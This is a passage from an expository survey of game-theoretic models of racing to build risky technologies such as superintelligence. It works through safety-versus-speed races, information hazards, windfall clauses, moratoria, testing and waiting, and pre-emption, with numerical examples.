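| Per step, *ζ* = 1 | Same total risk, later | No further risk |
| Per step, *ζ* above 1 | Less total risk | No further risk |
| Per month | More total risk | Disaster certain in the end |

The last row is the basis for the claim that slowing down is dangerous. In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, infers from this that a pause merely lengthens exposure. That doesn't follow, because the safest rate may be positive but still slower than the present one, and a temporary pause is not permanent stagnation.

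A bigger obstacle to applying the result to a race is that it assumes protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones, while racers mostly speed up the technology they are racing for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls over time as 1/(1 + *t*)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the chance of surviving for ever is about 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + *t* or faster, the chance is zero.

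The two models by Fudenberg and Koh fall on different sides of this distinction. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of capability. Stopping development therefore removes all further risk, and a laggard adds none by reaching levels the leader has already passed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger lasts as long as capability is ahead of safety, even while both firms pause. Safety research continues during the pause, so a pause of the right length ends the danger, while a permanent halt to all progress would leave it in place because safety research would stop too.

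A shared loss that arrives with success slows the firms a little, but one that continues until somebody succeeds gives them another reason to hurry. If we remove *K* from the worked race and assume instead that existing technology causes each firm an expected loss of 0.05 a year until the new invention ends the danger, the equilibrium condition becomes 3*h*² − 0.8*h* − 0.15 = 0. Each firm's effort then rises from 0.359 to 0.394.

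In the worked race, a patient firm is harder to deter because one firm's restraint only postpones the loss. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where joint restraint can prevent the disaster altogether, Fudenberg and Koh find that greater patience favours pacing if the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety.

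## Choosing how much safety to give up before the race is decided

The firms in the race above choose only how hard to work, and the finished technology is equally dangerous no matter who builds it. Real developers can also choose how much care to take, and care usually takes time. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on which their 2016 article is based, models this tradeoff between safety and performance as a simple game.

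Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The technology then works with probability *s* and causes a shared disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

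A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *η*, called enmity, is how much worse a rival's safe win is for the team than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Despite its name, enmity also depends on how bad the disaster is. In the forum essay's example, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. Losing is 2 points worse than winning and doom is 10 points worse, so *η* is only 0.2.

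Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Two teams differ in capability by *μ*/3 on average. If *μ* is 6, the average leader is two points ahead and can choose full safety without risking its lead. If *μ* is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

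### When both teams know who is ahead

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *Δ*, and it chooses safety *s*. To win, the laggard has to go below *s* − *Δ*. If it goes just below, it expects a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *η*)*s*. Undercutting the leader pays if

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *η*)*s*, which means *s* > *Δ*/*η*.

The leader therefore chooses *Δ*/*η*, the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the laggard, or 1 if its lead is larger than *η*.

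Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the laggard has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The laggard chooses 0.2, which brings its score level with the leader's at 0.5. The leader wins because the model gives it ties, but it would lose at any higher safety level. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2.

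If both chose full safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.5. But the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the laggard has nothing to gain from such a cut, and the race is perfectly safe.

### Enmity, the number of teams and information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. With *n* teams, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*(*n* − 1)). Teams that don't know any capabilities all choose *μ*/(*ηn*). Both levels are capped at 1.

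For the pair above, with *μ* = 1, private information raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. With no information, both teams are fully safe. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5 more than losing. But it loses 0.01 of safety in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the team has no reason to cut its safety.

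Private information is not always better than public. If the laggard's capability were 0.3 instead of 0.7, a leader that knew this would be fully safe, while one that didn't would still choose 0.6. Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
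| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Raising enmity or lowering *μ* never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when information is private and capability matters a lot. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent with private information, but raises it from 12 to 27 percent with public information. With private information, a team cuts corners only if its own capability is low, so a careless team can win only if every team is weak, which is less likely when there are more teams.

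The same reasoning explains why public information is the more dangerous kind at high *μ*. As *μ* grows, the chance that all *n* teams are weak falls as 1/*μ*^*n*, but the chance that the top two are close falls only as 1/*μ*.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. It is the paper's best-known result, but it is hard to apply. They thought AI research in 2013 fitted this state of ignorance quite well, since groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Nobody can restore that ignorance once it is lost, and they point out that secrecy between teams makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Their more practical suggestions are merging teams, sharing discoveries or aims to reduce enmity, and favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions gains little.

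### When the better performer can lose

In the 2016 model the highest score always wins, even if it is higher by a thousandth. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this rule with a contest success function for two states. If a state's performance (its capability minus its safety) is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at *m* = 5, 73 percent at *m* = 10 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the 2016 model returns. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

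The effect is easiest to see with two equally capable states that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning is worth *ηs* more than losing. The cost is *ε* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at

*s* = 2/(*mη*).

If the highest score always won, equal states would take no precautions. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety of 0.11 at *m* = 20 and 0.44 at *m* = 5, and they are fully safe once *m* falls to about 2.2.

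For the earlier pair, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, solving the two states' conditions numerically gives:

| Decisiveness *m* | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

The risk peaks before victory becomes certain, because at *m* = 20 the laggard, which takes less care, still wins one race in five. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar slight fall in risk at very high decisiveness in their simulations with public information. They proved that with private information or none, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero.

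Whether private or public information is more dangerous also depends on decisiveness, *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. At those values, the 2016 formulas give a risk of 49 percent with either private or public information, and 20 percent with no information. In the simulations, private information is riskier than public when *m* is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that.

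Public information does most harm when the two states learn that they are evenly matched. Each then has a strong reason to cut corners, but only if a small cut noticeably improves its chances, so this reason weakens quickly as decisiveness falls. With private information, the danger comes mostly from weak states that don't know whether they are far behind, and it shrinks more slowly as decisiveness falls. Public information also helps because a state that can see it is hopelessly behind stops taking risks to catch up.

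Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore disagree with the 2016 paper less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that public information could be safer than private information at low *μ* and low enmity, as the first row of the earlier table shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can also be safer at high enmity if the winner is less certain. They also confirmed that states which know nobody's capability are at least as safe as states which know only their own. But the general advice to keep capabilities secret no longer holds, because the right policy depends on *m*, which nobody has measured for any real technology.

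The historical evidence is thin. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state takes risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. As an example of a close race with public information, they give the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which the United States followed with its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 without setting off a race.

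These cases show states speeding up or staying calm, but the model is about how much safety they gave up, which missile counts don't measure. The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending and secrecy grew. The war had also become more urgent by then, so the change in decisiveness can't explain all of that growth.

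### Losers who can also cause a disaster

In the model so far, only the winner deploys anything. But a losing state may run dangerous tests during the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which total safety is a weighted average, with weight *γ* on the winner's safety and 1 − *γ* on the loser's. *γ* ranges from 1, which gives the original model, down to one half.

Risk rises as the loser's share grows, regardless of what the states know. With no information, the states' safety is multiplied by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *η*), which is 0.55 when enmity is 0.9 and the weights are equal. If the highest score always wins and *μ* is 1.44, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent.

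A state that takes precautions bears the full reduction in its own chance of winning, but if those precautions provide only half of the total safety, it gets less protection in return. It also gains little from making a rival's victory safer, because it barely prefers that victory to a disaster. Safety now also depends on the eventual loser, usually the less capable state, which tends to take less care.

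A state that fears disaster less also makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. They base the assumption on research about military casualties, but the result would hold for any rival that is less afraid of disaster.

### Sharing the prize

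Since enmity makes the race more dangerous, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profits. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the 2016 model and found that it could also make the race safer.

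The winner donates a share *τ* of the prize. Firms may value a donation less than keeping the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity" *d*, on the same scale as *η*, where 0 means a donation is as good as winning and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). If the winner donates the whole prize, the winner and the losers get the same thing, so no firm has a reason to give up safety.

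With two firms, *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge there is no disaster, and each firm gets 1 − *d* for certain. Signing is better for both firms if *d* is at most 0.42, which Bova and colleagues round to 0.4. So the firms would agree to donate the whole prize if they considered this less than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

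Firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause falls to 0.33, and firms would sign at a donation enmity of up to 0.67. This is higher than the enmity between the firms, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than see it go to the chosen causes.

A firm might sign early and then want to back out after discovering that it is ahead. To test this, Bova and colleagues considered a late clause, which firms choose when they already know everyone's capability. For the pair with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 71 percent is enough to make the leader fully safe. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, and the laggard's from 0.20 to 0.57. The leader might want a smaller pledge than the one it signed, but it would usually still prefer that one to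 none.

The calculation assumes that the clause takes effect only if every firm signs and that the winner then pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a technology might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The winner must also be able to divide the prize. That is possible with profits, 71 percent of which could go to charity, but not with the military superiority that a state might race for. Tan also considers an equal split of the prize in a model where the racers choose when to deploy.

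### A moratorium out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states that care nothing for each other would stop racing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. Each state knows who is ahead and can either pause, at a safety level of 1, or race at a safety level of 0.85, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 percent but forecasts of other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, are higher.

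A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe costs both sides *C*, and in a winner-takes-all race a safe loss is worth 0. The chance of winning follows the same formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. In the main case decisiveness is 10, so a state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. The paper's formulas then give the following outcomes for three sizes of lead:

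| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the states are level and *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The bottom row contains a case that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", which the symmetric games in the previous section could not produce. The frontrunner pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only real chance of winning. Pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it lowers the total risk from 15 to 6 percent, since a catastrophe now happens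 only if the laggard wins.

A smaller prize or a less decisive race makes a pause easier. If two states are evenly matched and the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Halving decisiveness to 5 has about the same effect, and it also lowers the *C* above which both states always pause from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe lower decisiveness as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always builds it, and the only uncertainty is which side does.

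Allowing a catastrophe to be much worse than losing only changes the scale of the payoffs in the 2016 model, though they present it as a departure from that model. If we add *C* to every payoff and divide by 1 + *C*, a catastrophe is worth 0 again, a win is worth 1, and the enmity is 1/(1 + *C*). A *C* of 9 is the same as an enmity of 0.1, which Armstrong and colleagues' model already covers.

The stag hunt depends on the new assumption that each state makes an all-or-nothing choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when two states can choose any safety level and know each other's capabilities, there is only one equilibrium. For evenly matched states at a decisiveness of 10, that equilibrium is full safety if *C* is at least 4. At a *C* of 3, each state would choose a safety of 0.8, even though the all-or-nothing game allows a full pause. A state that would not abandon a moratorium altogether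 may therefore still be willing to cheat on it a little.

Pausing also has unusually few drawbacks in this model. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without risk or any loss from the delay. The model therefore compares careless development with perfectly safe development and omits the possibility that a moratorium ends with the safety problem unsolved.

Whether *C* is high enough in practice depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The evidence is mixed, since Biden's successor revoked that order in January 2025, and public worry doesn't necessarily change what a government expects to gain by winning. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they accept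 that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. They claim only that a moratorium isn't always against a state's interest, which the model supports.

### What a single choice leaves out

In all of these games, the racers choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, and the rest is left to chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but their model does not include this process.

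The racers also can't see how careful their rivals are being until it is too late. "Public information" in these models means only that everyone knows how capable the others are. (Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* studies the separate question of whether a racer can see that its rival has stopped.) If the leader in the worked case could see the laggard cut its safety, and could respond before the race ended, it could start fully safe and give up only as much as it needed to stay ahead. The laggard would then gain nothing by cutting first. Without a chance to respond, the leader has to give up 0.6 of its safety in advance. The racers also can't punish a careless rival in a later round, as they can in the RAND report's repeated game, where the possibility of punishment makes restraint easier.

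This setup also holds fixed other things that change during a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures, so a race could become more dangerous near the end. States can also spy on each other, and spying saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two on its atomic bomb. Roussel and colleagues note that a state that loses the race to superintelligence may carry on and build its own.

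The racers also can't wait. Roussel and colleagues expect that a state that could wait would do so until more safety work was worth less to it than beating its rival to the prize. But in a one-shot game, a leader can't use part of its lead for another year of tests and then decide. It would also learn nothing from the tests, because every racer already knows the exact probability that its technology will cause a disaster.

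## Waiting to learn how dangerous a technology is

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous its technology is may gain by testing it before deployment. Suppose a finished technology is worth 1 to the developer if it is safe and costs it 5 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 percent. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. If the developer first spends one period on tests that reveal the truth, it will deploy only a safe technology. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff one period from now is worth 90 percent of the same payoff today, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published paper.)

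Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.5 but delays the prize, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.09. The option value of waiting is the difference, 0.41. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1991) reviews the economic theory behind this. A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the option to wait, and it should count the value of that option as part of the investment's cost. An expected profit is therefore not enough to justify investing now.

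With these payoffs, waiting is better than deploying now whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 percent. Waiting is still slightly better even if the tests catch a dangerous technology only one time in ten. Whether the developer can undo its decision matters more than how accurate the tests are. If it could withdraw a dangerous technology quickly enough to limit the loss to 0.5, deploying now would be worth 0.85, and it should not wait.

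### A rival that may not wait

Now suppose a rival has the same technology and, with probability *q*, deploys it during the tests and takes the whole prize. If the risk is private, the developer loses only its chance at the prize. Waiting is then worth 0.81(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.4 as long as *q* is below about 0.51.

If the disaster is shared, the developer also suffers when the rival deploys a dangerous technology. This lowers the value of waiting by another 0.5*q*, to 0.81 − 1.31*q*, so waiting is best only while *q* is below about 0.31. A shared disaster therefore makes the developer less willing to wait because, as in the patent race with a shared disaster, waiting doesn't protect it from a disaster its rival causes.

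Weaker tests also reduce the chance of a rival deploying that the developer can tolerate:

| Chance that the tests catch a dangerous technology | Value of waiting with no rival | Highest *q* for waiting, private risk | Highest *q* for waiting, shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The developer's choice can be bad for the two firms as a group. With perfect tests, a shared disaster and a *q* of 0.4, the developer deploys at once. The firms would lose a total of 10 in a disaster, so their joint expected payoff is −0.1. It would have been 0.45 if the developer had waited.

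The example assumes *q* is fixed, but a real rival would make the same calculation, and each side would have a reason to hurry if the other did.

### Letting someone else try first

A rival's deployment also gives a firm information about how dangerous the technology is, so the firm may prefer to let the rival go first if it would not lose too much by coming second.

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) study firms that learn from each other's decisions to invest. Some firms have an investment opportunity and others don't, and opportunities are more common when conditions are good. A firm can't tell that another has an opportunity until the other invests. A firm with an opportunity can invest now or wait to see how many others do.

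An example with two firms shows how this works. It is a version of the two-state example in *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, lecture notes from Ohio State University. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. A firm gets an opportunity to invest with probability 0.75 when conditions are good and 0.25 when they are bad. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. A firm with an opportunity therefore thinks conditions are good with probability 0.75 and expects a profit of 0.15 from investing. It would expect a profit of 0.3 if it knew that the other firm also had an opportunity, and a loss of 0.1 if it knew that the other had none.

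With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.169 to a firm if the other is sure to invest at once whenever it can, which is more than investing now is worth. If the other is sure to hold back, the firm learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth only 0.135, compared with 0.15 for investing now. In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests at once 89 percent of the time, which makes waiting worth exactly 0.15, the same as investing now. Each firm therefore earns no more than it would if it couldn't see the other, because the loss from delay cancels the gain from learning.

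With very many firms, Chamley and Gale find a period of low investment that ends in either a surge or a collapse. The collapse can happen even when conditions are good, because firms that see little investment take it as bad news.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study firms that see all the results of each other's trials and learn from them. Each firm faces a "two-armed bandit", which is a choice between two slot machines. One machine has a known payoff, and the other either never pays or pays at random times.

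Suppose the safe option earns 1 a year. The risky option, if it is good, produces successes worth 10 each at a rate of 0.2 a year, so it earns 2 a year on average. The discount rate is 10 percent, and *p* is the probability that the risky option is good. Trying it for a year costs 1 in lost safe income and brings 2*p* in expected successes. It also brings a 0.2*p* chance of discovering that the option is good, which is worth 10 because the firm can then earn an extra 1 a year forever. The expected benefit is therefore 4*p*, and a lone firm keeps trying until *p* falls to 25 percent, where the benefit equals the cost.

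If two firms share the results, a discovery is worth 10 to each, and the total rises to 6*p*. Together they should keep trying until *p* falls to 17 percent. Starting from even odds, they should stop after 8 firm-years of trials without a success, whereas a lone firm should stop after 5.5. But a firm that counts only its own gain still stops at 25 percent. Before that point, it would also rather let the other firm run the trials. At a *p* of 40 percent, for example, a year of trying costs a firm 0.2 in current income, and it could get the same information free from its rival's trial.

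Because of this free-riding, Keller and colleagues find too little experimentation in every Markov-perfect equilibrium of their model. Dong points out that the temptation to free-ride grows over time, because each period without a success makes the players more pessimistic. The opposite can happen if one player knows more than the other, because the better-informed player's continued effort may convince the other that the project is promising. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, describe another source of encouragement. A pioneer may experiment in the hope that a success will bring others back to the risky option and produce more information.

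Both kinds of model assume that a firm's failure does not harm the firms watching it. Chamley and Gale state that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and the state of the world. In Keller and colleagues' model, trying a worthless option harms only the player who tries it.

This assumption fails when the disaster is shared, because a developer that watches its rival learns whether the technology is dangerous too late to avoid the harm. In the opening example, suppose that either firm can earn 1 from a safe technology even if it comes second, and that the rival is about to deploy. If the risk is private, watching is worth 0.81 and joining in is worth 0.4, so the developer should watch. If the disaster is shared, watching is worth only 0.31, because the developer faces the expected loss of 0.5 either way. Joining in is then better, since it is still worth 0.4 provided a second user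 doesn't make the disaster worse.

When firms share the risk of a disaster, they may run too many trials instead of too few. A trial gives others useful information but also puts them at risk, and the firm running it ignores both effects. The usual incentive to let others go first should return if trials are small enough that an accident hurts only the firm responsible.

Firms can also do their own research while they watch. In Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), *Strategic investment evaluation*, two firms choose how quickly to gather information privately and when to invest publicly. The model has several equilibria, and in the one that is best for the pair, the firms behave differently. It may therefore be better for one firm to go first and the other to follow than for both to hesitate, at least when the first firm's mistakes harm only itself.

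### Learning from time, use or research

Economists and philosophers have also asked how fast a single decision-maker should introduce AI when its dangers are uncertain. Their advice differs partly because they assume different ways of learning about those dangers.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that time alone is enough to learn how dangerous a technology is. A planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would harm every sector using the technology, and half of those sectors could not switch back.

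Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the risk, from 20 percent to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40, even if nobody uses the technology. The planner therefore adopts it gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and the last after about 43, according to the model's formula.

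If the technology improves 1.8 percentage points faster, the first sectors switch after 9 years, but the last wait for 59. Faster growth makes the technology more attractive, but it also makes being stuck with a harmful version worse, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The second effect is very large in this example because the technology grows by 3.8 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The discounted value of future losses therefore shrinks by only about 0.2 percent a year, and a permanent loss counts as 500 times its initial yearly amount. A higher discount rate would weaken the case for such a long wait.

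Private firms adopt too early in this model because they ignore part of the damage to others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the last sectors would adopt the technology after about 31 years instead of 43. Each sector has only one firm, so there is no race. Among other remedies, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the estimated risk has fallen far enough.

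*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this advice depends on being able to learn about a technology's harms without using it. In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the level of adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

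Adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 6, harmful AI costs 5 on balance in each period, as in the opening example. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the risk is below *b*/*d*, or 17 percent. If the planner can learn from use and reverse the decision, full adoption is best up to a risk of

(1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the discount factor. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own working gives a plus.) At *δ* = 0.9, the limit is 28 percent. At a risk of 25 percent, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. But there is a 75 percent chance of finding that AI is safe and earning 1 in the second, which is worth 0.68 today.

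If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to be more careful. With the same payoffs, the best level of first-period adoption is 94 percent at a risk of 10 percent, and 57 percent at a risk of 15 percent. At 18 percent it is still 45 percent, although a planner who couldn't learn would adopt nothing. Above about 19 percent it drops to zero. The general results are as follows, where an optimist is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning:

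| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| Laboratory tests | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists do not change |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper it published, concludes that when people can discover harms only through real use, "the precautionary argument is turned on its head". That is true if adoption is reversible, but an optimistic planner should still slow down if it isn't.

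Gans mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which society can notice and respond to. Learning from use makes much less sense for an irreversible disaster, because people would discover the danger only when the disaster happened. Use could still help if it produced smaller accidents first. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning from early adoption to future work and note that early adoption might also increase the risk.

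In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, waiting helps because safety research continues to make the technology safer, and tests can also reveal how safe it has become. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting may allow for a safer operation, but the patient could die in the meantime.

The analysis counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching at once would then increase their life expectancy even with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit on that chance would be 33 percent.

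These are the limits for a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait, they should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from about 81 to 83 percent, but around 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes during the year. If research cuts the risk by 50 percent a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait would be 9.4 years in the slower case and 3.9 years in the faster one.

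A 19 percent chance of human extinction is an extraordinary risk to accept, and the result depends heavily on Bostrom's deliberate choice to leave out future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. However, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, though the paper does not recommend any particular policy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger.

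Bostrom recommends pausing late because researchers can learn more once they have the system to study. In one scenario from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the system is ready now, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10 percent.

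Bostrom also considers a developer that doesn't know the initial risk and runs tests as the research proceeds. The developer should launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't. In the scenario above, adding tests lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster research in later years, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing makes the developer better off in both cases, but only if it is willing to act on the results.

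These calculations assume that nobody else can launch during the pause. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner could use its lead to take extra precautions, but puts current leads at only a few months. In the scenario with a 20 percent initial risk, a three-month pause would lower the risk to about 15 percent. That is more than half the reduction the full 1.3-year pause would achieve, because the research is most productive at the beginning. To get the rest of the reduction, the frontrunner would have to keep waiting after its rivals had caught up.

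## Deploying early for fear of coming second

A frontrunner that keeps testing after its rivals have caught up may lose the prize to one of them. Moving early to avoid this is called pre-emption, and the standard model of it comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). In the model, two firms can adopt an existing technology that gets cheaper over time. The first to adopt earns more until the other follows, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts.

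Suppose adoption costs each of two firms 200 today, and the cost falls by 10 percent a year. A firm earns 10 a year while it is the only adopter and 4 a year once both have adopted. The discount rate is also 10 percent. The set-up follows the simplified version in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014), but the numbers are only illustrative.

The firm that comes second has no reason to hurry. By waiting another year it saves 10 percent of the cost in interest and another 10 percent because the price falls, and it gives up a profit of 4. It therefore adopts when the cost reaches 20, after 23 years. Discounted to today, the two firms' payoffs depend on when the first one adopts:

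| Year of first adoption | 8 | 9.2 | 11 | 13.9 | 18 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
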